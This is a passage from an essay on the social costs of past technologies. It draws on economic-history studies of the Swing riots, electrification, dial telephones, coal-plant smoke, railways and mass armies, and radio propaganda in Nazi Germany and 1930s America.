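Lost work led to violence in the countryside. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. From August 1830, labourers across England burned barns and hayricks, attacked officials and broke machines, often after sending threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". By 1832, there had been about 3,000 incidents in 45 counties.

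*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) matched threshing machines found in newspaper advertisements and farming surveys with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. Farmers who feared riots might have avoided buying machines, so Caprettini and Voth used soil type as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew more wheat on light soil than on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer riots. Before 1830, soil type had no clear relation to unrest.

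With the instrument, each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simpler calculation. The higher figure can't be literally true, because the roughly 600 machines in the data would then have caused 3,900 riots, more than actually took place. The estimate is probably too high because most machines never appeared in print. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements that mentioned one. If only about one machine in nine was advertised, the effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

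Machines were one of several causes of the riots. The harvest had been poor, news had arrived of revolution in France and Belgium, and many labourers had lost their grazing when landowners enclosed common land. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in those further away. Caprettini and Voth regard this result as tentative, but it suggests that people who could find other work were less likely to riot.

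Almost nobody died in the riots. Historians usually count no killings by the rioters and 19 executions, though a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities sent nearly 500 people to Australia as convicts. Other protests of the period were bloodier, though still on a small scale. In 1819 cavalry in Manchester charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people, many of them handloom weavers, who were demanding political reform, and about 18 died.

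Threshing employed far more people than later jobs lost to automation, such as telephone operating, so a lack of hardship doesn't explain the low death toll. The labourers mostly attacked property, the army put the rising down quickly, and parishes already gave some relief to the poor. The labourers also had no powerful allies, unlike Luther's followers, who had the support of princes with armies who stood to gain by taking their side. Hunger may have killed more labourers than executions did. Winter unemployment was 7.6% where threshing machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, but riot counts don't measure how many families went hungry as a result.

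### Factory acts, sewers and votes

Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Parliament limited children's hours in cotton mills in 1819 but appointed no inspectors to enforce the limits until 1833, 62 years after Arkwright's mill opened.

| Year | Law | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1824 | Repeal of the Combination Acts | Made trade unions legal, though Parliament restricted them again a year later |
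| 1832 | Reform Act | Gave the vote to more middle-class men, but few workers |
| 1833 | Factory Act | Banned children under nine from most textile mills and created inspectors |
| 1847 | Ten Hours Act | Limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills |
| 1848 | Public Health Act | Let towns set up health boards but seldom forced them to |
| 1867 | Second Reform Act | Gave the vote to many working-class men in towns |
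| 1871 | Trade Union Act | Gave unions secure legal status |
| 1875 | Public Health Act | Made local authorities responsible for sewers and clean water |

The factory acts were clearly a response to the technology, since they regulated mills and left most other child labour alone. The other reforms had mixed causes. Cholera, which reached Britain from abroad in 1831, greatly increased support for sanitary reform. Fear of revolution, heightened by the Swing riots, helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832. Action on coal smoke took longest. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956, four years after a smog killed at least 4,000 people in London.

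Simon Szreter argues that the Reform Act delayed sanitary reform by giving power in the towns to shopkeepers and other small ratepayers, who did not want to pay for sewers. In his account, only the wider vote of 1867 ended their control. Average life expectancy in Davenport's seven towns rose from 33 years in the 1860s to 35 in the 1870s and 39 in the 1890s, which fits this timing. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2023), in *New Perspectives on the Contribution of Sanitary Investments to Mortality Decline*, confirm that city health improved as spending on water and sanitation rose. But scarlet fever also became much less deadly after the 1870s, and American grain made food cheaper, so sewers don't account for all of the improvement.

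### Power or productivity

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress helped persuade him. They combine his later view with Thompson's argument that factories shifted power from workers to owners. Until 1824 the law banned workers from bargaining together, but it did not stop factory owners from agreeing not to hire people who had left another mill in the area. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832.

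Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers shared in the gains only after two changes. Technology such as railways and heavy industry created new tasks for people instead of only replacing them, and workers gained power through unions and the vote. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, likewise dates the main growth of new kinds of work to the second half of the century.

Economic historians who stress productivity reply, with good reason, that real wages began to rise in the 1830s and 1840s, decades before most workers could vote or unions had secure legal status. Allen's model produces the same turning point from investment alone. If Crafts is right that labour's share of national income barely fell, there was no large transfer to owners for unions to reverse. Workers' votes can't explain the early factory acts either, because Parliament passed them when few workers could vote.

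Acemoglu and Johnson's argument is stronger for living and working conditions than for wages. Wage figures leave out the length of the working day and the state of the water supply, and a worker could not get a sewer built by earning more. Life expectancy in towns began to rise only after 1867, about 30 years later than wages. A child who entered a Manchester mill in 1800, aged ten, would have been about 50 when real wages across the country were clearly rising and about 80 when the town became much healthier. David Manheim's claim that industrialisation hurt most of the people it first affected is based on delays of this length.

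## Electric power: accidents, jobs, strikes and health

The first public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. Over the next 70 years or so, electricity changed how people in rich countries worked, lit their homes and kept food fresh, without setting off a religious war or a wave of barn-burning. It is therefore the strongest candidate for a technology that changed society greatly with little harm during the transition. The case is strong on accidents and social conflict, fairly strong on jobs, and much weaker on air pollution, because smoke from coal-fired power stations killed thousands of infants before governments did much about it.

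### Why factories took forty years to benefit

In a short 1990 article, the economist Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Businesses had bought many computers with little visible effect on productivity, and David pointed out that electricity had been just as slow to show an effect. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats his figures for 1900. Two decades after Thomas Edison patented his light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery. That share took roughly another 20 years to reach half.

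The delay came mostly from factory layout. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. History News Network describes how owners stacked several floors around the engine and ran all the belts at the same speed. Machines had to stand where a belt could reach them, even if that meant carrying materials back and forth.

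At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's argument, this gained them almost nothing. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories could then occupy a single storey, with machines arranged in the order of the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) places the whole change between 1880 and 1930, and finds that the extra output from each worker and machine mattered more than the energy saved.

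Factories designed around electric power spread largely as companies built new plants, since few owners would demolish a working factory to get a better layout. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity in American manufacturing began to grow much faster only after the First World War, and they attribute the faster growth to these factories.

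Electricity's slow spread gave workers time to change trades and engineers time to find faults while few people were exposed to them. But a technology that takes decades to spread across a country can still reach a single town suddenly. The slow spread also delayed the benefits, and most American farms had no electricity until after 1935.

### New York's overhead wires

Electric arc lamps lit part of Broadway from December 1880. They ran on high-voltage current, and competing companies strung the wires on poles already crowded with telegraph and telephone lines. If a lighting wire sagged onto a telegraph wire, the telegraph wire could kill anyone who touched it. In October 1889 such a wire killed John Feeks, a telegraph lineman working above a street in Manhattan. His body hung in the wires for most of an hour in front of a lunchtime crowd.

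New York State had ordered companies to bury their wires in 1884, but most had not, and lighting companies used court injunctions to hold off the city. Feeks's death ended the stalemate. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Electric Murder", the city won in court, and workmen began cutting down dangerous wires. Much of the city lost its electric light that winter, and people celebrated the New Year by gaslight and candles.

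Electricity killed few people. George Westinghouse, whose company sold alternating-current equipment, reported that electric current killed 5 people in New York in 1888, while gas for lighting killed 23 and streetcars killed 64. Westinghouse had an interest in making electricity look safe, and far more homes used gas, so the comparison is unfair to gas. But in a city of about 1.5 million, 5 deaths is 0.03 per 10,000 people. Industrial Manchester's additional death rate around 1840 was more than 4,000 times as high.

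Deaths from electric current increased as electricity spread. In the 1970s it killed around a thousand Americans a year, or about 0.05 per 10,000. This figure doesn't subtract the deaths that electricity prevented. Gas and kerosene lamps had burned and suffocated people, so electric light may have reduced accidental deaths overall.

The linemen who worked on the wires faced much greater danger. The American electrical workers' union, founded in 1891, later recorded that in some places half of all linemen died on the job. That is hard to believe as a general rate, but the trade was clearly one of the most dangerous of its day.

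### Insurers and testing laboratories

Fire insurers acted faster than governments because they paid for the damage. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued rules for electrical installations in 1881, about a year after the first electric street lamps. In Britain, Parliament asked a society of engineers for similar rules in 1882. American insurers charged less to insure buildings that followed the rules and used approved parts, which gave owners a reason to comply even where no law required it.

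In 1897 engineers and insurers agreed on a National Electrical Code for the United States. A year later the new Underwriters Laboratories, which tested sockets, switches and wires, published its first list of approved products. The adjustment lag was about one year for the first fire rules and nine years for New York's overhead wires, compared with 62 years between Arkwright's cotton mill and the first factory inspectors.

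Public fear did not automatically lead to good rules. Edison, who sold direct current, used the accidents to argue for a ban on his competitors' alternating current. He also opposed burying the wires, saying that this would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops. Gas companies encouraged the panic too. If legislators had followed Edison's advice, they would have banned the system that later made it cheap to send power over long distances.

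### Telephone operators

In 1920 telephone companies employed about 4% of young, white, American-born women who had jobs. An operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By around 1890 inventors had built machines that could do this, but AT&T, which ran most of the network, began to install them only in the late 1910s. Each new subscriber added a possible connection to every existing one, and manual switchboards in large cities could no longer handle the calls. Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's network in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and AT&T converted its last exchange in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021) examines why the company took so long.

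In any one town, however, the change to dial telephones took minutes. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studied 2,845 American cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed to dial by 1940. The timing was partly due to chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed in 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not change until 1939. When a city changed, the number of young women working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

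To find out what happened to women already in the job, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees on a genealogy website to follow them. They compared operators in cities that changed to dial with operators elsewhere, and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

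Ten years later, operators in the cities that changed were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. The change made women who still worked about 10 points more likely to move into a lower-paying occupation. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 18 were working for the telephone company again after a year and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, but many had spent time unemployed and now earned less.

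The harm fell mainly on the minority of women who had made a career of the work and expected to stay, and these averages understate their loss. As many as 40% of operators left every year, usually while young, so many of the women in the study would have left even without the machine.

Young women who entered the labour market later did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because other jobs grew by almost as much as telephone work shrank.

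| Job | Change in share of young working women after a city adopted dial |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.5 percentage points |
| Typist or secretary | +0.5 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.8 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.1 |

Typists earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less, and the youngest women were the most likely to work in restaurants. Much of the growth in typing jobs was in local industries that had not employed typists before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that doctors, lawyers and other employers had already wanted such workers but could not compete with the telephone company for them. The evidence for this is indirect. The census did not record wages until 1940, and the data cannot rule out a fall in young women's pay of up to 10%.

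The recovery also depended on the state of the economy. Young women's employment did fall after the change to dial in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, so the women who lost the chance to work as operators could get office jobs that many other women could not.

### Strikes along a Swedish power line

Sweden had little coal but large rivers, and the state began building hydroelectric plants early in the twentieth century. The share of parishes connected to an electricity grid rose from less than 5% in 1906 to more than 40% by 1916. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) used this expansion in *More Power to the People* to test whether electricity caused labour conflict.

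Prosperous or rebellious places might have sought electricity first, so the study focused on 192 parishes that gained access because they lay between two large state power plants the government wanted to connect. Before the line arrived, these parishes did not have significantly more strikes than the rest of the country.

Access to the line raised strike activity by about 11%. This is the increase in one plus the number of strikes, a measure used because most parishes had no strikes in a given period, so the increase in strikes themselves was probably larger. For a parish that averaged 0.3 strikes, the result implies a rise to about 0.45, an increase of about half.

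Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes that workers might have called to block new technology, out of more than 5,600 in Swedish records from 1891 to 1920. Strikes for higher wages rose by about 10% on their measure, while strikes against pay cuts and layoffs rose by about 3%. The increase came in parishes that already had a lot of industry. The local labour force also grew by about 11%, so employers needed workers and could less easily replace strikers.

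The contrast with the Captain Swing riots is striking but incomplete. Between a quarter and a half of strikes in most periods had mixed or other causes, and the estimates by sector are too imprecise to prove that wage demands increased more than defensive strikes. Electric motors also did threshing and other farm work, as the machines of 1830 had in England, and agriculture's share of the population fell by about 2 percentage points. Farm labourers did not strike more, but they had no lasting national union until 1918, so some may have lost their work without being able to organise a protest.

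Strikes are not a direct measure of danger either, and the Swedish statistics do not record violence, though some occurred. In 1908 a bomb on a ship in Malmö that housed British strikebreakers killed one man. But most strikers were bargaining over a share of the gains, which was much safer than fighting over whether the machines should exist.

### Infant deaths near coal-fired power stations

Air pollution did far more damage. *Canary in a Coal Mine* (Clay, Lewis and Severnini, 2016) studies the United States from 1938 to 1962, when electricity production grew sevenfold and utilities opened 270 large coal-fired plants. Because pollution dropped sharply about 30 miles from a plant, the paper compares infant deaths in counties within 30 miles with those in counties 30 to 90 miles away, before and after each opening. Infant deaths are a useful measure because infants respond quickly to bad air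 and have no decades of past exposure to estimate.

On average, a new plant added 0.6 infant deaths per 1,000 births each year, an increase of about 2%. Infant deaths clearly rose in counties where most homes already had electricity, but new plants had no clear effect where few homes had it, even though they polluted the air there too.

The likely explanation is that electricity in the home saved about as many infants as the smoke killed. Hydroelectric plants supplied power without smoke, and infant deaths fell as they expanded, which supports this explanation. Farm families without electricity had spent more than ten hours a week fetching water. Electric pumps brought running water into their houses, so parents could wash their hands, clothes and feeding bottles more often. Refrigerators kept milk from spoiling, and electric lights and cookers replaced kerosene lamps and coal stoves that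 filled rooms with fumes.

Early power plants reduced infant deaths because they brought electricity to many homes. Once most homes had electricity, another plant added little benefit but just as much smoke, and infant deaths rose.

In an earlier version of their paper, Clay and colleagues estimated that pollution from coal-fired power was killing 3,500 infants a year by 1962. At that rate, 87,500 infants would have died from 1938 to 1962, but the true figure must be lower because utilities burned much less coal at the start. The estimate leaves out adults, who also die from polluted air and probably did so in larger numbers. It also compares nearby counties, so it misses deaths from smoke that drifted further. But homes and railways burned less coal in these years, partly because they had switched to electricity and other fuels. Without electricity they would have burned more, so some of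 the smoke would have been in the air anyway.

Utilities did little to control pollution before the 1960s. Clay and colleagues calculate that taller chimneys, fabric filters or earlier hydroelectric dams would have saved infants' lives for less than $1 million each, the value economists assign to a life in 1940. Congress passed the first Clean Air Act in 1963, 81 years after Edison's first New York power station opened, and set enforceable national limits only in 1970. That lag is as long as those for the worst harms of the steam age.

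### Why accidents led to rules sooner than smoke did

A person electrocuted on a pole died in public, at a known place and from an obvious cause. Fires that began at badly made switches were often as visible and as easy to trace. Nobody could tell which infants had died from power station smoke, because infants also developed fatal pneumonia from many other causes. Few American cities measured air pollution before the 1950s, and researchers needed data on millions of births to detect the deaths from smoke.

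Electrical accidents also endangered people who had influence. Overhead wires threatened voters, newspaper readers and shopkeepers in the country's richest city, and electrical fires cost insurers money. Enslaved Africans and the children in early cotton mills had no comparable way to make others reduce the dangers they faced. Unlike electricity's other victims, linemen had little influence at first, and many died before their union gained much power.

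Engineers could test a new socket or switch in a laboratory before thousands of people used it, and a manufacturer could redesign a faulty one without shutting down the grid. The printers of Luther's pamphlets and the crews of the first ships to carry smallpox had no way to run such a test. But no laboratory at the time of electrification could have measured the effect of a power station on infants 20 miles away.

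Electricity may also have done little harm because Britain already had institutions that could limit the damage. By 1882 the country had employed factory inspectors for almost half a century, many towns had health boards, fire insurers and popular newspapers, and unions were growing. People had built many of these institutions in response to steam-powered industry and crowded towns. The same electrical faults might have done much more harm in the England of 1780, when such institutions were far weaker.

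### Whether electricity can be separated from what it powered

Electricity made radio propaganda possible, powered munitions factories and made the moving assembly line practical. Critics of the favourable view can fairly argue that counting only shocks, fires and smoke leaves out electricity's most dangerous uses.

Researchers can partly rule out other causes of the local effects. Feigenbaum and Gross found no change in the number of electricians, car mechanics or truck drivers when a city adopted dial telephones, so their results for telephone operators probably don't reflect the spread of electric power or motor vehicles. Molinder and colleagues' results changed little when they left out the parishes closest to the power plants, where construction might have caused a boom.

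These comparisons can't show how many deaths in the world wars to attribute to electricity, because the wars struck early and late adopters alike. Even a tiny share would change the total. If electricity accounted for 1% of the deaths in the Second World War, that would be at least half a million people, several times the number of infant deaths in the estimate for American coal smoke.

An assessment of electricity that includes the munitions it helped produce should also include refrigerated vaccines, X-ray machines and the pumps that supplied cities with clean water. Nobody has measured the harms or the benefits of these uses. The evidence that the transition to electricity did little harm covers only its use for light and power, and even that conclusion depends on excluding smoke from power plants.

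## Mass armies, radio and new weapons, 1900–1945

Electric motors drove the machines that made shells and aircraft for two world wars. Wars and massacres killed more people between 1900 and 1945 than in any earlier half-century, yet life expectancy rose in most of the countries that measured it. Technology contributed both to the deaths and to the rise in life expectancy. There is good evidence on how railways enlarged armies and fairly good evidence on how radio changed votes, but nobody has measured how many more people would have survived if railways and radio had not existed.

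### The death toll

| Event | Estimated deaths | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15–22 million | Artillery and gunfire; hunger and disease among civilians |
| Armenian genocide, from 1915 | 0.6–1.5 million | Massacre, forced marches and starvation |
| Russian Civil War, 1917–1922 | 7–12 million | Typhus, hunger, fighting and executions |
| Influenza pandemic, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | Influenza and pneumonia |
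| Soviet famine, 1932–1933 | 5–9 million | Hunger after the state seized grain |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 50–85 million | Hunger, combat, massacre and bombing |
| Holocaust, 1941–1945 | About 6 million Jews | Gas, shooting, hunger and disease |

The rows overlap, because the totals for the two world wars include most Armenian and Jewish victims. Apart from influenza, the events in the table killed between 77 million and 128 million people. Much of the uncertainty concerns China, where nobody kept a reliable count of the dead. Historians also disagree about whether to include famines far from the fighting, such as the one that killed 2 million to 3 million people in Bengal in 1943.

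The influenza pandemic is the hardest event to attribute. Troopships and crowded army camps helped the virus spread, but a pandemic in 1889 had crossed Europe by rail in peacetime and killed about a million people worldwide. India, thousands of miles from the trenches, lost at least 12 million people to influenza, most of them in the autumn of 1918. The war probably made the pandemic worse, but a dangerous new strain could have killed millions even without the war.

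Life expectancy in the United States rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 66 in 1945. The world average rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 46 in 1950, as cleaner water, vaccines and better food saved lives, especially those of children. But life expectancy reflects the death rates of a single year, so comparing 1900 with 1950 leaves out the wars in between. U.S. life expectancy fell to 39 in 1918 and recovered within a year.

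The danger also varied by place. The Second World War killed about 36 to 62 people per 10,000 a year worldwide. Poland lost roughly one person in six, or about 280 per 10,000 a year, which is at least twice the Holy Roman Empire's rate in the Thirty Years' War. Sweden and Switzerland had the same technologies as their neighbours but stayed neutral and lost very few people.

### Railways and armies of millions

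Before railways, an army mostly ate what it could take from the land it crossed. Napoleon's soldiers moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they stayed in one place. Trains could bring food, ammunition and fresh troops to the same front for years, and the telegraph let generals command forces spread over hundreds of miles.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) measured how much difference this made, using the army sizes of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and only the years in which each country was at war.

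| Century | Average wartime forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2.76 million | 3.4% |

Armies were about 2 million men larger on average after 1859 than before, the year France made the first major military use of railways in a campaign in Italy. Onorato and colleagues found no significant jump in army size across the great powers after the French Revolution of 1789, although many political scientists date the mass army to the Revolution because it gave citizens a nation to fight for. The French army had 732,000 men in 1794, only twice as many as in 1747, and more than 5 million by 1918.

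Many other things changed after 1859, so Onorato and colleagues also compared army sizes with the length of each country's railway network. Every additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. When they accounted for track length, most of the jump in army size after 1859 disappeared, as we would expect if railways caused it. In a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816, the figure was only 7,000 to 11,000 soldiers, so we can be much more confident about the direction of the effect than about its size.

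Onorato and colleagues doubt that governments built more railways because they wanted large armies. They say governments expecting war tended to nationalise their railways or influence their routes, and seldom built more track in total. They also compared Britain's army with its navy, which had much less use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150% and the army by 1,231%. This fits their argument that railways helped armies grow, but Britain was also fighting a different kind of war in 1917, with a long land front to hold.

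Excluding the world wars from the data weakens the link between railway track and the share of the population in uniform, but the link between track and army size generally holds. Nationalism may also have mattered more once trains could supply large armies. Higher literacy, which Onorato and colleagues use as a rough measure of nationalism, was associated with larger armies only where the railway network was extensive.

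### Timetables and the outbreak of war in 1914

The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the outbreak of the First World War on railway timetables. Derrick, in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, explains why general staffs cared so much about trains. In 1870 Prussia used its railways to assemble 462,000 soldiers on the French frontier against 270,000 French troops, and won the war. A double-track line could carry 12 trains a day then and 60 by 1914.

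Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its generals planned to defeat France in about six weeks by marching through Belgium, then move the army east by train before Russia was ready. The plan could work only if Russia mobilised slowly and Germany did not wait. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914, and Germany declared war on Russia two days later.

That evening Kaiser Wilhelm II asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to leave France alone and send the whole army against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The National Archives notes that the general staffs had never tested their elaborate plans, and that all of them had adopted a rule of "no improvisation". A former head of the German army's railway section later wrote that the trains could have gone east.

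In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military machinery overwhelmed diplomacy. He argues that Russian and French leaders knew mobilisation risked war, and that the continental governments gave remarkably little thought to the terms of a settlement. Dale Copeland replies that the order of the mobilisations hardly matters. In his view, Germany's leaders preferred a European war to a limited punishment of Serbia because they believed Russia would soon be too strong to defeat.

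Railways are also part of Copeland's explanation. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) reports that in December 1913 France and Russia agreed on new lines that would let Russia move its divisions to the front up to 30% faster by 1917 or 1918. German generals feared that their plan would soon stop working. These planned railways may therefore have contributed as much to the outbreak of war as the timetables of 1914 did.

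Stevenson nevertheless thinks new technology was "more peripheral on land" than at sea. The great powers' military spending rose by about 50% between 1908 and 1913, but on land they competed mainly by training more men. They were responding to Russia's recovery from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and to repeated crises over Morocco and the Balkans.

Those crises are the best evidence against Taylor. In the winter of 1912–13, European governments had nearly 750,000 more soldiers under arms than normal in peacetime. Their railways were much like those of 1914, yet they avoided a general war. Railways made delay dangerous, but political leaders had to decide that the quarrel was worth the risk. Hamilton and Herwig, in *War Planning 1914*, attribute the war to decisions by small groups of leaders in each country.

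### Nitrogen, shells and bombs

Explosives and crops both need nitrogen in a chemically usable form. Before the First World War, much of it came by ship from saltpetre deposits in Chile. In 1913 the German company BASF opened a plant that made ammonia from nitrogen in the air, using a process that the chemist Fritz Haber had invented and the engineer Carl Bosch had enlarged:

**N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃**

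The reaction that makes ammonia needs a catalyst, a high temperature and about 200 times atmospheric pressure. Factories can turn the ammonia into fertiliser, or into nitric acid, which they use to make TNT and other explosives.

Britain's navy cut Germany off from Chile's nitrate in 1914. Many historians believe the German army would have run short of explosives within a year or two without synthetic nitrogen. About half of the 9 million to 10 million soldiers who died in the war died after 1915, so an early peace could have saved as many as 5 million. This is an upper limit because Germany would have further expanded an older method of making nitrogen compounds, and a shortage of shells might have led to a truce instead of peace.

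Farmers and arms factories competed for the same nitrogen. German farms received much less fertiliser, harvests fell, and hunger under the British blockade killed perhaps 400,000 to 760,000 civilians. The main benefit of synthetic nitrogen came decades later, too late for most of the soldiers who faced the shells. Nearly half of the world's people now depend on food grown with it.

Artillery caused more than half of the casualties on the Western Front. In the week before the Battle of the Somme in 1916, British guns fired about 1.5 million shells, nearly all of them brought by train. Unlike in most earlier wars, weapons killed more soldiers on the Western Front than disease did, partly because of artillery and partly because vaccines and cleaner camps protected soldiers from typhoid and other infections.

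Aircraft killed far fewer people than artillery, but they could reach civilians hundreds of miles from the front. German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain in the First World War. In the Second World War, Allied bombing killed some 350,000 to 600,000 people in Germany and 330,000 to 500,000 in Japan, which together made up about 1% to 2% of the war's deaths.

The Japanese figure includes deaths from the atomic bombs that American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, which killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. That March, a raid on Tokyo with ordinary firebombs had killed about 100,000 people in one night, but it required about 280 bombers rather than the single bomb used on Hiroshima. By 1954 the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nuclear weapons caused a tiny share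 of the period's deaths, but they made it possible for a few people to kill more people in a single day than both world wars had killed.

Much of the killing needed no advanced weapon. The historian Lizzie Collingham estimates that hunger and related diseases killed at least 20 million people in the Second World War, about as many as died in uniform. German forces let some 3 million Soviet prisoners die, mostly of hunger, cold and disease. In the Holocaust, trains carried Jews from across Europe to camps where the SS murdered about 2.7 million people, mostly with gas. German units and their helpers also shot about 2 million Jews, usually close to their homes. The railways and gas chambers let the Nazis kill more people in less time, but even without them, rifles and hunger would have killed millions.

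### Radio before and after the Nazis took control

The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, while the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy, kept the party off the air. These results contradict Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, who said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, studied two sudden changes in German radio broadcasts. Until 1929 radio carried almost no politics. The government then introduced pro-government political news and gave airtime to other parties, but not to the Nazis or Communists. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, five weeks before the last partly free election. He took over the stations and filled them with Nazi propaganda before the vote.

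Adena and colleagues calculated radio signal strength in each locality from the transmitters' position and power, then compared changes in the vote in places with good and poor reception. Radio reduced the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled it. They estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. In March 1933 the effect reversed, and radio raised the Nazi share to 43.9%, from an estimated 41.0% without it.

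Many places with good reception were near large cities, so they could have differed from other places in other ways. But reception had no effect on political outcomes before radio began to carry political news, and its effect reversed when control of the stations changed. A lasting difference between city and country would not explain that reversal.

Even in 1933, radio accounted for only about a quarter of the Nazis' electoral gain since November 1932. Hitler's government also arrested Communist leaders, closed opposition newspapers and let its supporters attack Social Democratic meetings. Hitler was already chancellor when the Nazi broadcasts began, so radio helped him consolidate power he already held.

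Once the dictatorship was secure, radio was more directly linked to persecution. In places with a long history of antisemitism, it increased denunciations and deportations of Jews, and the number of antisemitic letters that Germans sent to a Nazi newspaper. Adena and colleagues identified these places partly by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death, almost 600 years earlier. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, the broadcasts had the opposite effect. The propaganda seems to have persuaded people who were inclined to agree with it and put off some who were not.

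Hitler's speeches are an even harder test of the idea that new methods of persuasion brought the Nazis to power. He spoke at 455 public events between March 1927 and March 1933, using loudspeakers and, from 1932, a chartered plane. At least 4.5 million people attended. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) compared areas within 10 kilometres of a speech with areas Hitler had not visited.

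Nazi organisers sent Hitler to large, competitive places that were easy to reach, so simply comparing the areas he visited with those he didn't would be misleading. Selb and Munzert therefore matched each area he visited with others that had seemed equally likely to get a visit, based on population, earlier results, local party strength and distance from an airfield. They then compared how the vote changed from one election to the next. In the parliamentary elections, nearly all the differences were within 1% of eligible voters, and most could have been due to chance.

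The one clear gain came in the second round of the presidential election, in April 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and hardly campaigned himself. Hitler flew to 21 events but still lost, 53% to 37%.

Selb and Munzert measured only what Hitler's visits added to the rest of the Nazi campaign. If newspapers and gossip carried his speeches across the country, their comparison would miss that effect, though the Nazis' own national paper sold few copies. Other studies found that the party gained more votes where its local branches held more events. It is therefore safer to conclude that a speech by Hitler changed few votes nearby than that Nazi campaigning was useless.

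Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, reached about 30 million American radio listeners a week in the 1930s without government backing. He supported President Franklin Roosevelt at first, turned against him by 1936, and later spread antisemitic and pro-fascist views. Hills and mountains blocked his signal in some counties for reasons unrelated to politics, and Wang (2021) used this in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* to study his effect on votes.

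A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to Coughlin's broadcasts lowered Roosevelt's share of the vote in 1936 by about 2.4 percentage points. The effect was stronger in counties with more Catholics. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Wang estimated that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt, compared with 6% to 20% in typical studies of news media. Cities with greater exposure to the broadcasts in the late 1930s were also about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation.

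Roosevelt nevertheless won 46 of the 48 states in 1936. He was an excellent broadcaster, and newspapers and rival stations could answer Coughlin freely. From 1939, stations began to refuse Coughlin airtime under a new industry code, and he left the air the following year. A demagogue who didn't control the state could therefore change many minds, but he could not silence the replies. By March 1933, Hitler had the power to decide who else could speak, although he was no better a speaker than he had been in November 1932.

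### Alliances, empire, economic collapse and ideology

Alliances turned Austria's quarrel with Serbia into a war among five great powers within days. Competition for empire had already drawn Austria and Russia into the Balkans as Ottoman rule collapsed there. It later led Japan into China and Germany into eastern Europe in search of land and raw materials. Alliances and competition for empire explain well who fought whom, but they explain less well why the wars were so large, since Europe had had both for centuries.

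Economic collapse is the best explanation for the timing of Hitler's rise. The Nazis were a fringe party in 1928, before the slump that had put about 6 million Germans out of work by early 1932. Selb and Munzert also point to weak institutions and to voters' loss of faith in the established parties. Britain and the United States suffered mass unemployment without becoming dictatorships, so the slump was not enough by itself.

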